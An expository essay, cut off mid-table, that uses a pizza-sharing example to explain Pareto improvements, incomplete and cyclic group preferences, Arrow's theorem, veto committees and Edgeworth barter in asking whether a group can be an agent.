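# Can a group without a single utility function act as an agent? Group choice through Pareto-improving steps

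## What is a Pareto improvement, and what would make a group an agent?

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one member of a group better off and none worse off, by the members' own preferences. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wanted to base economics on how people rank things because he saw no accurate way to measure the pleasure they get from them. The idea lets economists assess trades, taxes and treaties without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. It also bears on the older question of whether a group can be an agent. The members of a household, a firm or a parliament often want different things, yet the group sometimes moves from one state to the next in so orderly a way that people speak of what it wants. Whether such a group is an agent, and in what sense, depends partly on how its members' preferences combine.

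*Why Not Subagents?*, an online essay about systems made up of several decision-makers, uses the example of two people, John and David, who must share one pizza. We start with three toppings. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom.

Here, a preference is a person's or a collective's comparison between options, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). John's preferences are complete because, for any two toppings, he either prefers one or considers them equally good. They are also transitive. He prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, and he also prefers pepperoni to anchovy.

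Anyone with complete and transitive preferences over a finite menu has a utility function, a numerical scale on which a higher number always means a preferred option. One way to build it is to score each topping by the number of toppings, itself included, that it is at least as good as. John's pepperoni then gets 3, mushroom 2 and anchovy 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so 100, 7 and 0 would work just as well.

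A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to settle choices that involve risk. Suppose the pizzeria offers John a coin toss between pepperoni and anchovy in place of a certain mushroom pizza. His expected utility from the toss is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. With the first set of scores, that is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as mushroom. With the second, it is 50, compared with 7 for mushroom. Both scales rank the pizzas in the same order, but only the second puts the toss above mushroom, so the gaps between the numbers have no meaning until we know which gambles John would take. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, worked out how to build a utility scale from choices between gambles.

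If John and David have a mushroom pizza, swapping it for pepperoni is a Pareto improvement, because both prefer pepperoni. Swapping mushroom for anchovy pleases David and hurts John, while swapping anchovy for pepperoni does the reverse. On this short menu, pepperoni and anchovy are both Pareto-efficient outcomes, meaning that no feasible Pareto improvement remains from either, and mushroom is not. Efficiency is a weak standard. Anchovy meets it even though it is John's worst topping, because David would lose by giving it up.

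### Unranked options and equally good ones

Suppose John and David adopt the unanimity rule, under which the group leaves its current state only if no member objects. We can then naturally say that the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Pepperoni and anchovy are harder to rank because the pair will not move from either one to the other, which an observer might take for indifference.

The pair has incomplete preferences, meaning that it leaves anchovy and pepperoni unranked rather than ranking them as equally good. Adding a small bonus to one option shows the difference. Someone who finds two options equally good will choose whichever comes with a small extra. So if the pair were indifferent, it would give up a plain anchovy pizza for pepperoni with a few free olives, assuming that both men like olives. But David still prefers the anchovy pizza and objects to the switch. If the olives go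 on the anchovy pizza instead, John objects to giving up plain pepperoni for it.

Philosophers call this the Small Improvement Argument, a name due to Ruth Chang, and they mostly apply it to individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong. In general, if A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is better than A but not better than B, then A and B cannot be equally good. Versions for preferences go back to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce published one that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

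For a single person, the argument faces some well-known objections. Perhaps she does rank the two careers but doesn't know enough to see how. Perhaps "at least as good as" is vague in the way "bald" is, so that one of the ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which; John Broome defends a similar view. Chang herself holds that such options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. These objections have little force in the case of John and David, because each man's ranking is complete and known, nothing in it is vague, and the gap follows from the rule they have adopted. A critic could still insist that the pair has some deeper ranking which the rule fails to express, but he would have to explain where it comes from, since the two men's rankings alone do not supply it.

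So the pair has no utility function, even though each man has one. A utility function for the pair would give the same number to any two toppings between which the pair has no preference. Mushroom and anchovy would get the same number, because one man or the other blocks the swap in either direction. Anchovy and pepperoni would get the same number for the same reason. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have to be equal, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

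*Why Not Subagents?* describes the general problem, which arises whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. If pepperoni and anchovy were the only pizzas, assigning them equal numbers would fit the pair's behaviour. Once pepperoni with olives is also an option, no assignment of numbers fits, because the pair prefers it to plain pepperoni but has no preference between either of them and anchovy.

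A weaker kind of scoring is still possible, in which a preferred option always gets a higher number but a higher number doesn't always mean a preference. For John and David, any scale that puts pepperoni above mushroom will work. Leaving ties aside, anchovy can be at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The only comparison common to all three rankings is pepperoni over mushroom, which is also the only one John and David agree on. The pair's preferences therefore correspond to a set of rankings, and so far there is no basis for choosing one of them.

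### Majorities that go in circles

A group that keeps getting stuck might prefer to vote. Suppose a third diner, Mia, joins the table, and the three agree to decide by majority vote. Mia likes mushroom best, then anchovy, then pepperoni.

| Vote | For the first topping | For the second topping |
|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni or mushroom | John, David | Mia |
| Mushroom or anchovy | John, Mia | David |
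| Anchovy or pepperoni | David, Mia | John |

Every pair of toppings can now be compared. But the majority prefers pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, so no topping is best. The majority's preferences are not transitive, even though each diner's are. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) begins with it.

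The usual objection to choosing in a circle is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then pays to exchange C for B, and pays once more to get A back. She has lost 30 cents, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that the collector can weigh stamps and money together, and that at every stage some sum, however small, is worth paying for the next swap. People have disputed both assumptions. If both hold for the majorities at the table, a pizzeria could charge the group for each change of topping until it returned to its original pizza.

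Circles also produce path dependence, meaning that where a group ends up depends on the order in which options were offered. Suppose the diners vote on pepperoni against mushroom and mushroom against anchovy, then vote between the two winners. Pepperoni and mushroom win the opening votes, and pepperoni wins the final. If the opening votes are instead pepperoni against anchovy and mushroom against anchovy, then anchovy and mushroom reach the final, and mushroom wins. Whoever sets the agenda can get either result without changing anybody's mind.

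Under the unanimity rule, the same three people would never switch toppings. They disagree about which of any two toppings is better, so all three toppings are Pareto-efficient and the group keeps whichever one it starts with.

In work published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that limits how much a better voting method can help. It covers procedures that combine the rankings of a finite number of members, over more than two options, into a group ranking. No such procedure can meet all five of these conditions: it accepts every possible combination of members' rankings, always returns a complete and transitive group ranking, follows every unanimous strict preference, ranks each pair of options using only the members' rankings of that pair, and has no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.

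Majority voting fails because its results need not be transitive, and the unanimity rule fails because its results need not be complete. Calling the unanimity rule's unranked pairs ties would make its results complete. The group's strict preferences would still be transitive, but its ties need not be. For example, mushroom could tie with anchovy and anchovy with pepperoni, while pepperoni beats mushroom. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a procedure with transitive strict preferences but intransitive ties can satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions. Allan Gibbard showed that every such procedure contains a "liberum veto oligarchy", a set of members whose joint strict preference always becomes the group's, and any one of whom can block a group strict preference that opposes his own. Under the unanimity rule, everybody belongs to the oligarchy.

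Arrow's procedures also receive only rankings, with no information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. He left that information out on purpose because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. People who are willing to add utilities across people have more procedures to choose from.

### Three standards for calling a group an agent

Arrow at first required a group to have a ranking because he thought collective choice should reflect rational choice. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that this attributes a property of individuals to groups. Arrow later gave a different reason, that a transitive ranking makes the result independent of the path taken to it. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that only the individual members of a group make decisions, not the group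 itself. On their view, a group without a ranking is not defective, because the group is not a separate chooser whose preferences could be inconsistent.

Other writers allow that a group can be an agent, and they use at least three different standards for it.

The consistency standard concerns only a group's choices. A group meets it if its choices are consistent and it does not forgo gains it could have had. Consistency here means that no dealer can lead the group through a circle of trades that leaves it worse off, which is known as a money pump. The standard rests on a family of results called coherence theorems, according to which a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. John and David have no utility function as a pair, yet they cannot go in circles, because every swap they accept raises both men's utilities. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that they still lose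 something over a series of offers and would gain by agreeing beforehand. If that is right, the pair avoids the money pump but still fails to meet the standard.

The goals standard is stricter about what lies behind a group's choices. The group must have goals and representations, meaning some picture of how things are, and act on them. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, the philosopher Philip Pettit, who later developed a full account with Christian List, describes the "functional marks of an intentional subject". A group has these marks if its actions make sense given goals and representations that can be identified independently, and if it revises its representations as evidence comes in. An obvious objection is that if the members' own attitudes wholly explain what the group does, there seems to be little reason to credit the group with a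 mind as well.

The predictive standard depends on a group's behaviour, not its internal workings. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. This standard could easily become trivial. If a stone is assigned a utility function that gives everything the same value, whatever the stone does is optimal, so the description predicts nothing. They therefore add the notion of a non-trivial agent, one whose way of acting differs between at least two circumstances.

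A group can meet one of these standards and fail another. A city council may have a written transport plan, order traffic counts, and revise the plan when the counts differ from what it expected, yet its votes may still cycle among three designs for a bridge. The council then fails the consistency standard on that matter, but it may well meet the goals standard, since Pettit asks only that a group behave rationally in general and within the relevant domains. A school of fish turning away from a predator might meet the predictive standard, though few people would say that the school represents the sea in any way beyond what each fish perceives.

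The philosopher David Strohmaier argues that success in predicting a group's behaviour could never be enough for the group to count as having a mind. He uses cases in which two distinct groups have the same members at all times. For example, five neighbours might make up both a chess club and a tenants' committee. Someone who watches them hire a hall may be unable to tell which group hired it, but the neighbours know, because they know what they decided and in which capacity. Strohmaier concludes that correct talk of a group's beliefs and intentions depends on the group's inner workings. This need not be much of a problem for a defender of the predictive standard, since Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that predictable, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to the philosophical idea of agency.

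Acting together is different from being a group agent. In John Searle's example, people scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain, and on another day dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, but it does not follow that the troupe has a mind of its own. The members of a group agent also need not share its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds in order to win the space race, but who cares only about a career and a mortgage.

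Whether a group without a single utility function can act as an agent therefore depends on the standard. John and David pass the consistency standard if immunity to the money pump is enough, but perhaps fail it if forgone gains count against them. They fail the goals standard because their arrangement contains no goal beyond what each man wants. Whether they pass the predictive standard depends largely on what counts as rational. Any single utility function that ranks pepperoni above mushroom must also place anchovy above or below at least one of them, so it predicts a swap that one of the men will refuse. A model of a chooser with two scales, who moves only when neither score falls and at least one rises, predicts every swap they make.

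## How does a group choose if every member has a veto?

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David's menu has two more pizzas on it than the three they disagree about. Both men like plain cheese least and sausage best. The full table of utilities is:

| Diner | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The pair always has a pizza on the table. From time to time a waiter offers to replace it with another. If the new pizza would leave either man worse off, he vetoes the swap. Otherwise they take it. Neither man thinks about what the waiter might offer later.

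There are twenty possible swaps, because each of the five pizzas could be swapped for any of the other four. David and John accept eight of them. They will trade cheese for any other pizza. They will trade mushroom for pepperoni, which raises David from 1 to 2 and John from 2 to 3, or for sausage. They will trade pepperoni or anchovy only for sausage, and they won't trade sausage for anything. Eight of the twelve refused swaps are the reverse of the accepted ones. The other four are the swaps in both directions between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni, which fail because David prefers anchovy and John prefers the other pizza.

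### Same offers, different pizza

Suppose the kitchen has run out of sausage and the pair starts with cheese. The waiter offers mushroom, then pepperoni, then anchovy. They accept the mushroom, swap it for pepperoni, and keep the pepperoni because John objects to anchovy.

On another evening the waiter makes the same three offers but starts with anchovy. Both men prefer anchovy to cheese, so they take it. David then vetoes mushroom and pepperoni, so they keep the anchovy pizza. Of the six possible orders of the offers, the two that begin with anchovy end there, and the other four end at pepperoni. A waiter who knew both men's preferences could therefore decide which of them gets his way, but he could not leave either man worse off than he was at the start.

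The longer menu still has no utility function, because anchovy is unranked against both mushroom and pepperoni, while pepperoni beats mushroom.

*Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences "strongly incomplete" if they contain three options arranged like this, and argues that nothing else stands in the way of a utility function. Suppose a system leaves some options unranked but has no such triple. If A is unranked against B, and B against C, then A must also be unranked against C, because otherwise the three would form the forbidden triple. The options therefore fall into classes, with options ranked against each other only if they are in different classes. Between any two classes, the rankings all run the same way. If x beat y and y beat x′, with x and x′ in the same class, then x would beat x′, which contradicts their being unranked. Numbering the classes from worst to best gives a utility function,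 provided that the system stays put when two options have the same number. If the menu had no mushroom pizza, for example, pepperoni and anchovy would form one class between cheese and sausage, and the utilities could be 0, 1, 1 and 2.

### Why the swapping stops, and where

The pair can't go in circles, so on a finite menu it must eventually stop. In this case it stops after at most three swaps (cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, sausage). With infinitely many options it might never stop, for example if the kitchen kept adding ever smaller amounts of sausage.

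The sum of the two men's utilities is 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage. Every swap they accept raises the sum, but the pair is not maximising it, because David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, which would raise the sum from 4 to 5.

The pair may also stop before it reaches an efficient outcome. With sausage back on the menu, sausage is the only Pareto-efficient pizza. Suppose the waiter makes three offers, each chosen at random from the five pizzas with equal probability. An offer of the pizza they already have changes nothing. Starting from cheese, the pair ends with sausage 48.8% of the time, pepperoni 23.2%, anchovy 16.8%, mushroom 10.4% and cheese 0.8%. So more than half the time, the pair ends with a pizza that both men would have given up for sausage, because the waiter never offered it. With twenty offers, the chance of this falls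 to about 1%.

If the waiter offers every pizza once, in any order, the outcome will be efficient. Suppose the pair finished with one pizza when another would have been a Pareto improvement on it. When the waiter offered the better pizza, what they had was no better for either man than the pizza they finished with. The offer was therefore a Pareto improvement on what they had, and they would have taken it. After that, neither man's utility could have fallen, so they could not have finished with the worse pizza.

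This argument depends on the form of the offers. If the waiter will give sausage only in exchange for pepperoni, a pair with cheese can't use his offer, and he has to repeat it once they have pepperoni. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that such offers can also make it worth trading down. If the restaurant is full of vegetarians who want to swap their sausage pizzas for mushroom, a pair with pepperoni should take a mushroom pizza and trade it for sausage. The veto rule forbids the first trade because both men like mushroom less than pepperoni.

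The men could instead judge each pizza by what they expect to get for it. Its value to them would then change over the evening. A mushroom pizza, for example, would be worth less as closing time approached and the chances of finding a vegetarian shrank. A man who looks ahead might also veto an improvement. If John has cheese and the waiter offers anchovy, John gains 1 by accepting, but he knows that David will then block pepperoni, which is worth 3 to John. If there is no sausage and John thinks the chance of a later pepperoni offer is above one in three, he does better on average by refusing. An efficient outcome is therefore guaranteed only if the members judge each offer on its merits and the waiter goes through the whole menu.

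### Working back from behaviour to a committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, the John of the pizza example, asked the reverse question, whether we can always describe a system that refuses certain swaps in both directions as a committee whose members have vetoes. His example is a system that will swap a cheese pizza for pepperoni or mushroom, and either of those for a pizza with both toppings, but never swaps pepperoni and mushroom for each other. A committee of two behaves the same way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping.

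Wentworth answers that such a committee exists for any consistent preferences over finitely many options. Preferences are consistent if no chain of them leads back to its starting point. To build the committee, we draw an arrow from each option to every option that the system prefers to it. We then pick two unranked options, such as anchovy and pepperoni, and add an arrow from anchovy to pepperoni. This cannot create a circle, because a circle would need an existing chain of arrows from pepperoni to anchovy, and the system would then already have ranked them.

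We can sort a diagram without circles into a single line in which every arrow points upwards. We use that line as the ranking of one committee member, who will veto any move from pepperoni to anchovy. If we reverse the added arrow and sort again, we get a member who vetoes the opposite move. We repeat this for every unranked pair. Every member of the resulting committee accepts the swaps that the system accepts, and at least one member vetoes each swap that it refuses.

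For John and David's menu, which has two unranked pairs, this recipe produces a committee of four, but John and David are enough. The only other ranking that respects everything they agree on puts anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni, and a diner with that ranking would veto only what John or David had already vetoed.

Only the system's refusals are evidence that it is a committee. David alone would accept all eight swaps that the pair accepts, but he would also swap mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy, which the pair refuses. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) proved a more general result in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*. If we require only that each choice be at least as good as the status quo, one complete ranking can account for a system's choices whenever no chain of those choices leads back to its start. We need a second member only when we also assume that the group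 never passes over an option that every member would prefer.

A system whose preferences never form a circle may still not behave like a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose a diner will swap cheese for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni, but refuses to swap cheese for pepperoni. Her preferences don't form a circle, but no such committee would choose as she does. Any member who accepts the first two swaps must rank pepperoni above cheese, so no member would veto the direct swap. Bossert and Suzumura use the same pattern to show that preferences without circles can still fail to be transitive. Wentworth avoids the problem by defining a system as preferring B to A whenever some path of preferences leads from A to B. His result therefore doesn't cover every system whose preferences have no circles.

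In *Efficient and Non-Deteriorating Choice*, Bossert and Sprumont (2002) studied a group that chooses from a menu that includes its status quo, where an observer sees only the choices. They worked out how far such a record can be used to test whether n members could have made the choices, if every choice was efficient and left nobody worse off than the status quo.

Efficiency alone allows any choice when a group has two or more members, since two people with exactly opposite rankings make every option efficient. But if the members also have vetoes and a chain of the group's choices leads up from mushroom to pepperoni, a group that chooses efficiently will never choose mushroom from a menu that also has pepperoni. Conversely, two members can account for any record of choices that satisfies this condition if there are at most five options, as on John and David's menu. In general, n members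 are enough if there are fewer than 2(n + 1) options, so for any finite menu some committee is large enough.

### A menu that needs three members

The order dimension of a system's preferences is the smallest number of members, each with a complete ranking, that can reproduce those preferences. The members' rankings must all agree on the pairs the system ranks and on no others. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the idea in 1941. Complete preferences have dimension 1, and John and David's have dimension 2.

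One menu that needs three members comes from a family of patterns called standard examples, which *Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (2013) describes in terms of sets. The smallest one relevant here can be written as a pizza menu. There are three toppings, ham, olives and capers, and each pizza has one or two of them. The group accepts a swap only if it adds a topping and keeps the one already there. It will swap a ham pizza for one with ham and olives, but not for one with olives and capers.

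Three diners can behave this way. Each gives 4 points to their favourite topping, 2 to the next and 1 to the last, and scores a pizza by adding up the points for its toppings.

| Pizza | Hugo | Olga | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Olives | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Capers | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ham and olives | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Ham and capers | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Olives and capers | 3 | 5 | 6 |

When the group has ham and the waiter offers to swap it for olives and capers, Hugo vetoes the swap because he would drop from 4 to 3, although Olga and Carl would both gain. Similarly, only Olga objects to swapping olives for ham and capers, and only Carl objects to swapping capers for ham and olives. If any one of them left, the other two would accept a swap that the three of them refuse.

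No other pair of diners could produce the group's choices either. *Some frustrating questions on dimensions of products of posets* (2023) gives a short proof that also applies to the pizzas. Suppose one person vetoed both the move from ham to olives and capers and the move from olives to ham and capers. If he likes ham at least as much as olives, he also likes ham better than ham and capers, so he would veto adding capers to a ham pizza. If he likes olives better than ham, he would veto adding capers to an olive pizza. The group accepts both of these changes, so one person can't cast both vetoes. The same reasoning applies to any two of the three vetoes, so each must come from a different diner.

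A menu must have at least six options before it can need three members. *Forcing Posets with Large Dimension to Contain Large Standard Examples* (Biró, Hamburger and colleagues, 2014) gives the general rule that, for any n of at least 2, a menu of at most 2n + 1 options never needs more than n members. With four toppings, the one-topping and three-topping pizzas make a menu of eight that needs four members, and the pattern continues as toppings are added. The committee can therefore grow to half the length of the menu. A system with a thousand options might need five hundred members, and it would be hard to say that a committee that large explained anything. But two members are enough for a menu of any length if all that matters about a pizza is how much pepperoni and how many mushrooms it has.

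Working out the number can be hard. A computer can quickly check whether two members are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the same question for three or more is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as menus grow.

The order dimension is also a poor guide to how many members a real group has. Twenty diners, ten with John's ranking and ten with David's, behave just like John and David. If an observer sees only choices from the full menu, while only the status quo changes, Bossert and Sprumont's results imply that two members could have produced any record that a larger committee could.

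### One person with several scales

Economists also arrived at sets of utility functions by studying a single person who can't rank every option. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice between gambles that doesn't assume every pair of options can be compared. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later proved a theorem in which such a person's preferences have the same structure as those of a committee whose members each have a veto.

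A lottery is an option that gives prizes with known probabilities. Suppose a person's comparisons of lotteries satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness. In particular, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change how she compares them, and her preferences do not jump when probabilities change slightly. Then there is a set of utility functions such that she counts one lottery as at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second.

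With lotteries, whether a member vetoes can depend on the gaps between their utilities as well as the order. Suppose John and David have pepperoni, and the waiter offers them a gamble between sausage and anchovy. David accepts at any odds because he prefers both pizzas to pepperoni. John's utility is 4 for sausage, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy. If the chance of sausage is p, his expected utility from the gamble is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, so he vetoes it when p is below two-thirds.

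At exactly two-thirds, the gamble is a Pareto improvement because David gains and John neither gains nor loses. A member's utility can therefore stay the same when the group moves to something it strictly prefers. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) identified the class of preferences that can be represented by a suitably well-behaved set of utilities that all rise whenever the person strictly prefers the new lottery.

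Dubra and his co-authors also show that the set of utilities is unique in a well-defined sense, but this doesn't determine how many members the group has. A third diner whose utility was the average of David's and John's would never change a decision, because the average can't fall unless one of their utilities falls. We could add any number of such diners without changing the group's choices.

The economist Truman Bewley applied the same idea to beliefs in 1986. His decision-maker has one utility function but a range of probabilities, and she leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability in the range. Bewley called this inertia. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%. She will refuse a bet that pays her $10 if it rains and costs her $5 if it doesn't, because at 30% she loses 50 cents on average. She will also refuse the other side of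 the bet, because at 60% she loses $4 on average. Any one probability in the range can block a move, just as John or David can.

*Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) describes how a single person could choose when several acceptable options are available at once. She first keeps only the options that beat her status quo on every one of several criteria. If there are none, she stays with the status quo. Otherwise, she picks the best of them according to a utility function that combines the criteria. If she has no status quo, she maximises that function over the whole menu. Her choices are consistent in that, for example, if she would choose an option from a menu when her status quo is something else, she would also keep it if it were her status quo.

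When John and David get one offer at a time, they choose as one person of this kind would if that person's two criteria were David's utility and John's. But suppose they have cheese and the waiter offers a pepperoni pizza and an anchovy pizza at once. Both are Pareto improvements, and the veto rule doesn't determine which one they take. Masatlioglu and Ok's chooser has an overall utility function for such cases. John and David have none unless they agree on one, so they need some other way to decide, such as flipping a coin or going with whoever speaks first.

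A person's refusal to swap two options in either direction is, by itself, weak evidence of a committee, because models of a single chooser also allow it. Ortoleva, writing on the status quo in economic theory, notes that people favour what they already have in many experiments and in markets for pension plans, household electricity and car insurance. Economists have explained this by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, which needs only one person and one reference point. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) later described a chooser who maximises utility within limits set by her current holdings.

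### When the same place is two different states

Some systems appear to have opposite preferences because an observer doesn't see everything that has changed. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Someone who didn't record where a traveller had arrived from would see her move from Boston to New York on one trip and from New York to Boston on another, and might conclude that she could cycle between them indefinitely.

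Wentworth treats New York reached through Washington and New York reached through Philadelphia as two states that differ in a hidden variable, the route. If we split Boston in the same way, the traveller prefers New York on the Washington route and Boston on the Philadelphia route, so her preferences no longer form a circle. She has no preference between the two New Yorks, because no journey leads directly from one to the other. Wentworth mainly applies this idea to financial markets, where the hidden variable is the distribution of wealth among traders.

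He claims that whenever a system's later preferences depend on how it reached its present state, we can always split that state in two, and keep splitting until the history no longer matters. But if any split is allowed, we can explain away any behaviour. If we counted each A as a new state, the stamp collector who pays to trade from A to C to B and back to A would never return to the same state, but she would still lose 30 cents each time round.

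A split is worth making when we can observe the hidden variable separately, or when it helps to predict what the system does next. Wentworth discusses a system that notices it has gone round once and then stops. Its visible state is the same as before, but it now remembers the circle, so we can predict that it will refuse the next offer. Real groups often keep their hidden state in written records. For example, a council's minutes may record a promise to spend money evenly, which would explain why it approved a playground in one district and rejected an identical one in another. Without the minutes, those decisions may look inconsistent.

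### Do the members have to exist?

The construction can also reproduce the traveller's preferences with two members. Both prefer New York on the Washington route and Boston on the Philadelphia route, but one ranks both Philadelphia states above both Washington states and the other does the reverse. They disagree only about journeys that nobody can make. It would be odd to infer from this that the traveller has two parts, one favouring Philadelphia and the other Washington.

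Wentworth uses the idea for more than describing choices. He suggests that human behaviour approximates that of a committee of utility-maximising parts, and he expects that a full scan of a human brain would be more likely to reveal several optimisers negotiating than just one. Readers of the essay objected that this doesn't follow, because people who say that the mind has parts usually mean more than that its preferences have gaps, and a gap may come from missing information or too little time to think. Similarly, a person can behave as if she maximised a utility function without having one represented in her brain.

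The first of Wentworth's two replies is that the description isn't empty, because a committee can only represent a system that avoids circles, and many possible systems don't. This is true, at least until we start splitting states, but it only shows that the description fits some systems and not others.

His other reply concerns how the system is built. He conjectures that evolution will rarely produce a system that behaves like a committee unless it is made of parts with vetoes. A system made of such parts doesn't waste resources by going in circles, even if the parts' preferences change. Without them, a system avoids circles only by luck, and almost any small change to its design will make it start going in circles.

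This would be a stronger reason to look for parts if we knew how common the alternatives are. A single ranking also avoids circles, as do the rankings produced by small changes to it. Wentworth has also weakened his own case. In 2019 he wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with preferences that have gaps, but he withdrew the claim in *Why Not Subagents?* because he had come to think that members with vetoes can gain by a contract that fills the gaps. If he is right, selection against waste should also work against committees that leave their gaps open.

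A household or a council clearly has members, but it is uncertain whether each member has a veto. Suppose the pepperoni lover and the mushroom lover in Wentworth's committee can each spoil the pizza until he gets what he wants. If they have pepperoni, the mushroom lover can scrape it off at no loss to himself, leaving them both with plain cheese. The members and their tastes haven't changed, but the group has moved to an outcome that is worse for one of them and better for neither.

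## Does a group that reaches an efficient outcome maximise anything?

If each man owns his own food, neither can scrape the toppings off the other's pizza, and food changes hands only if both agree. Suppose John and David now make separate pizzas, and own a kilo of pepperoni and a kilo of anchovies between them. Their tastes are milder than before. Both like both toppings, but John cares more about pepperoni and David more about anchovies. With x kilos of pepperoni and y kilos of anchovies, John's utility is x^0.75 × y^0.25 and David's is x^0.25 × y^0.75. Whatever the prices, John would spend three-quarters of his income on pepperoni and David would spend a quarter.

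Each man starts with half a kilo of each topping, which gives him a utility of 0.5. If David swaps 250 grams of pepperoni for 250 grams of John's anchovies, both men rise to 0.57, and no further trade can help one without hurting the other. Suppose David instead starts by trading 200 grams of pepperoni for only 100 grams of anchovies. This is still a Pareto improvement, because John rises to 0.609 and David to 0.505. But they can no longer reach the outcome where both have 0.57, because John would have to give up some of his gain. Depending on the trades they make, John can finish with anything from about 685 to 805 grams of pepperoni, and all of these outcomes are efficient.

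Francis Edgeworth described barter of this kind in the nineteenth century. *On the stability of Edgeworth's barter process* (Uzawa, 1989), a reprint of a paper from the early 1960s, contrasts it with the market process that Léon Walras described, in which prices adjust before any trade becomes final. The outcome of Walras's process depends only on what people owned at the start. Under it, John and David would get the even division, with both toppings at the same price. In Edgeworth's process, the outcome also depends on which trades people make along the way.

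*Stability of a Competitive Economy* (Negishi, 1962) describes the version economists call the Edgeworth process. People trade at current prices, so each person gives up goods worth as much as those he receives. They trade whenever such an exchange would benefit somebody and hurt nobody. Meanwhile, the price of a good rises if people want more of it than there is, and falls if they want less.

No trader's utility ever falls, and the limited supply of goods limits how far it can rise. It is harder to show that trading doesn't get stuck at bad prices. Suppose a dollar's worth of pepperoni would do John more good than a dollar's worth of anchovies, and the reverse for David. They could then swap a dollar's worth and both gain. So if trading has stopped, the same good must give everybody the most benefit per dollar. The economist Frank Hahn assumed that this good would be in short supply at the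 current prices. Its price then rises and its advantage shrinks, until trading restarts or prices settle. As Negishi points out, the assumption holds if the benefit a person gets from one good doesn't depend on how much they have of the others, but it can fail if goods are close substitutes. Uzawa proved convergence from any starting point under further assumptions.

The economist Foley argues that real markets are closer to barter than to Walras's process, because people can discover the right prices only by trading at wrong ones. Voluntary trades reliably lead to a point where no gains remain, but there is usually a continuous range of such points. Two people with the same tastes and initial goods can end up with different amounts. *Market clearing and price formation* finds that repeated barter between pairs of traders converges to a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand,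 under what it calls broad and reasonable hypotheses. This need not conflict with path dependence, because an efficient division is normally a competitive equilibrium for people who already own their shares of it, so there may be many equilibria for the barter to reach.

Like the pizza swaps, every trade raises the sum of the two men's utilities. It also raises the sum if we count John's utility twice, or give the two utilities any other positive weights. So a rise in one of these sums doesn't show that the pair is trying to maximise it.

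### The same goods at different prices

Perhaps the pair has a utility function over its total stock of pepperoni and anchovies, even if it has none over who gets what. Economists often model a whole country this way, using a representative agent, which is an imagined utility maximiser whose choices would match the country's.

Whether this works for John and David depends on how income is divided between them. If John's share of their total income is s, the two men together spend 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.5s of that total on pepperoni and the rest on anchovies. With one kilo of each, the amounts spent are also the prices per kilo.

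| John's share of income | Spent on pepperoni | Price of pepperoni in anchovies | John gets | David gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 750 g pepperoni, 250 g anchovies | 250 g pepperoni, 750 g anchovies |
| 3/4 | 5/8 | 5/3 | 900 g pepperoni, 500 g anchovies | 100 g pepperoni, 500 g anchovies |

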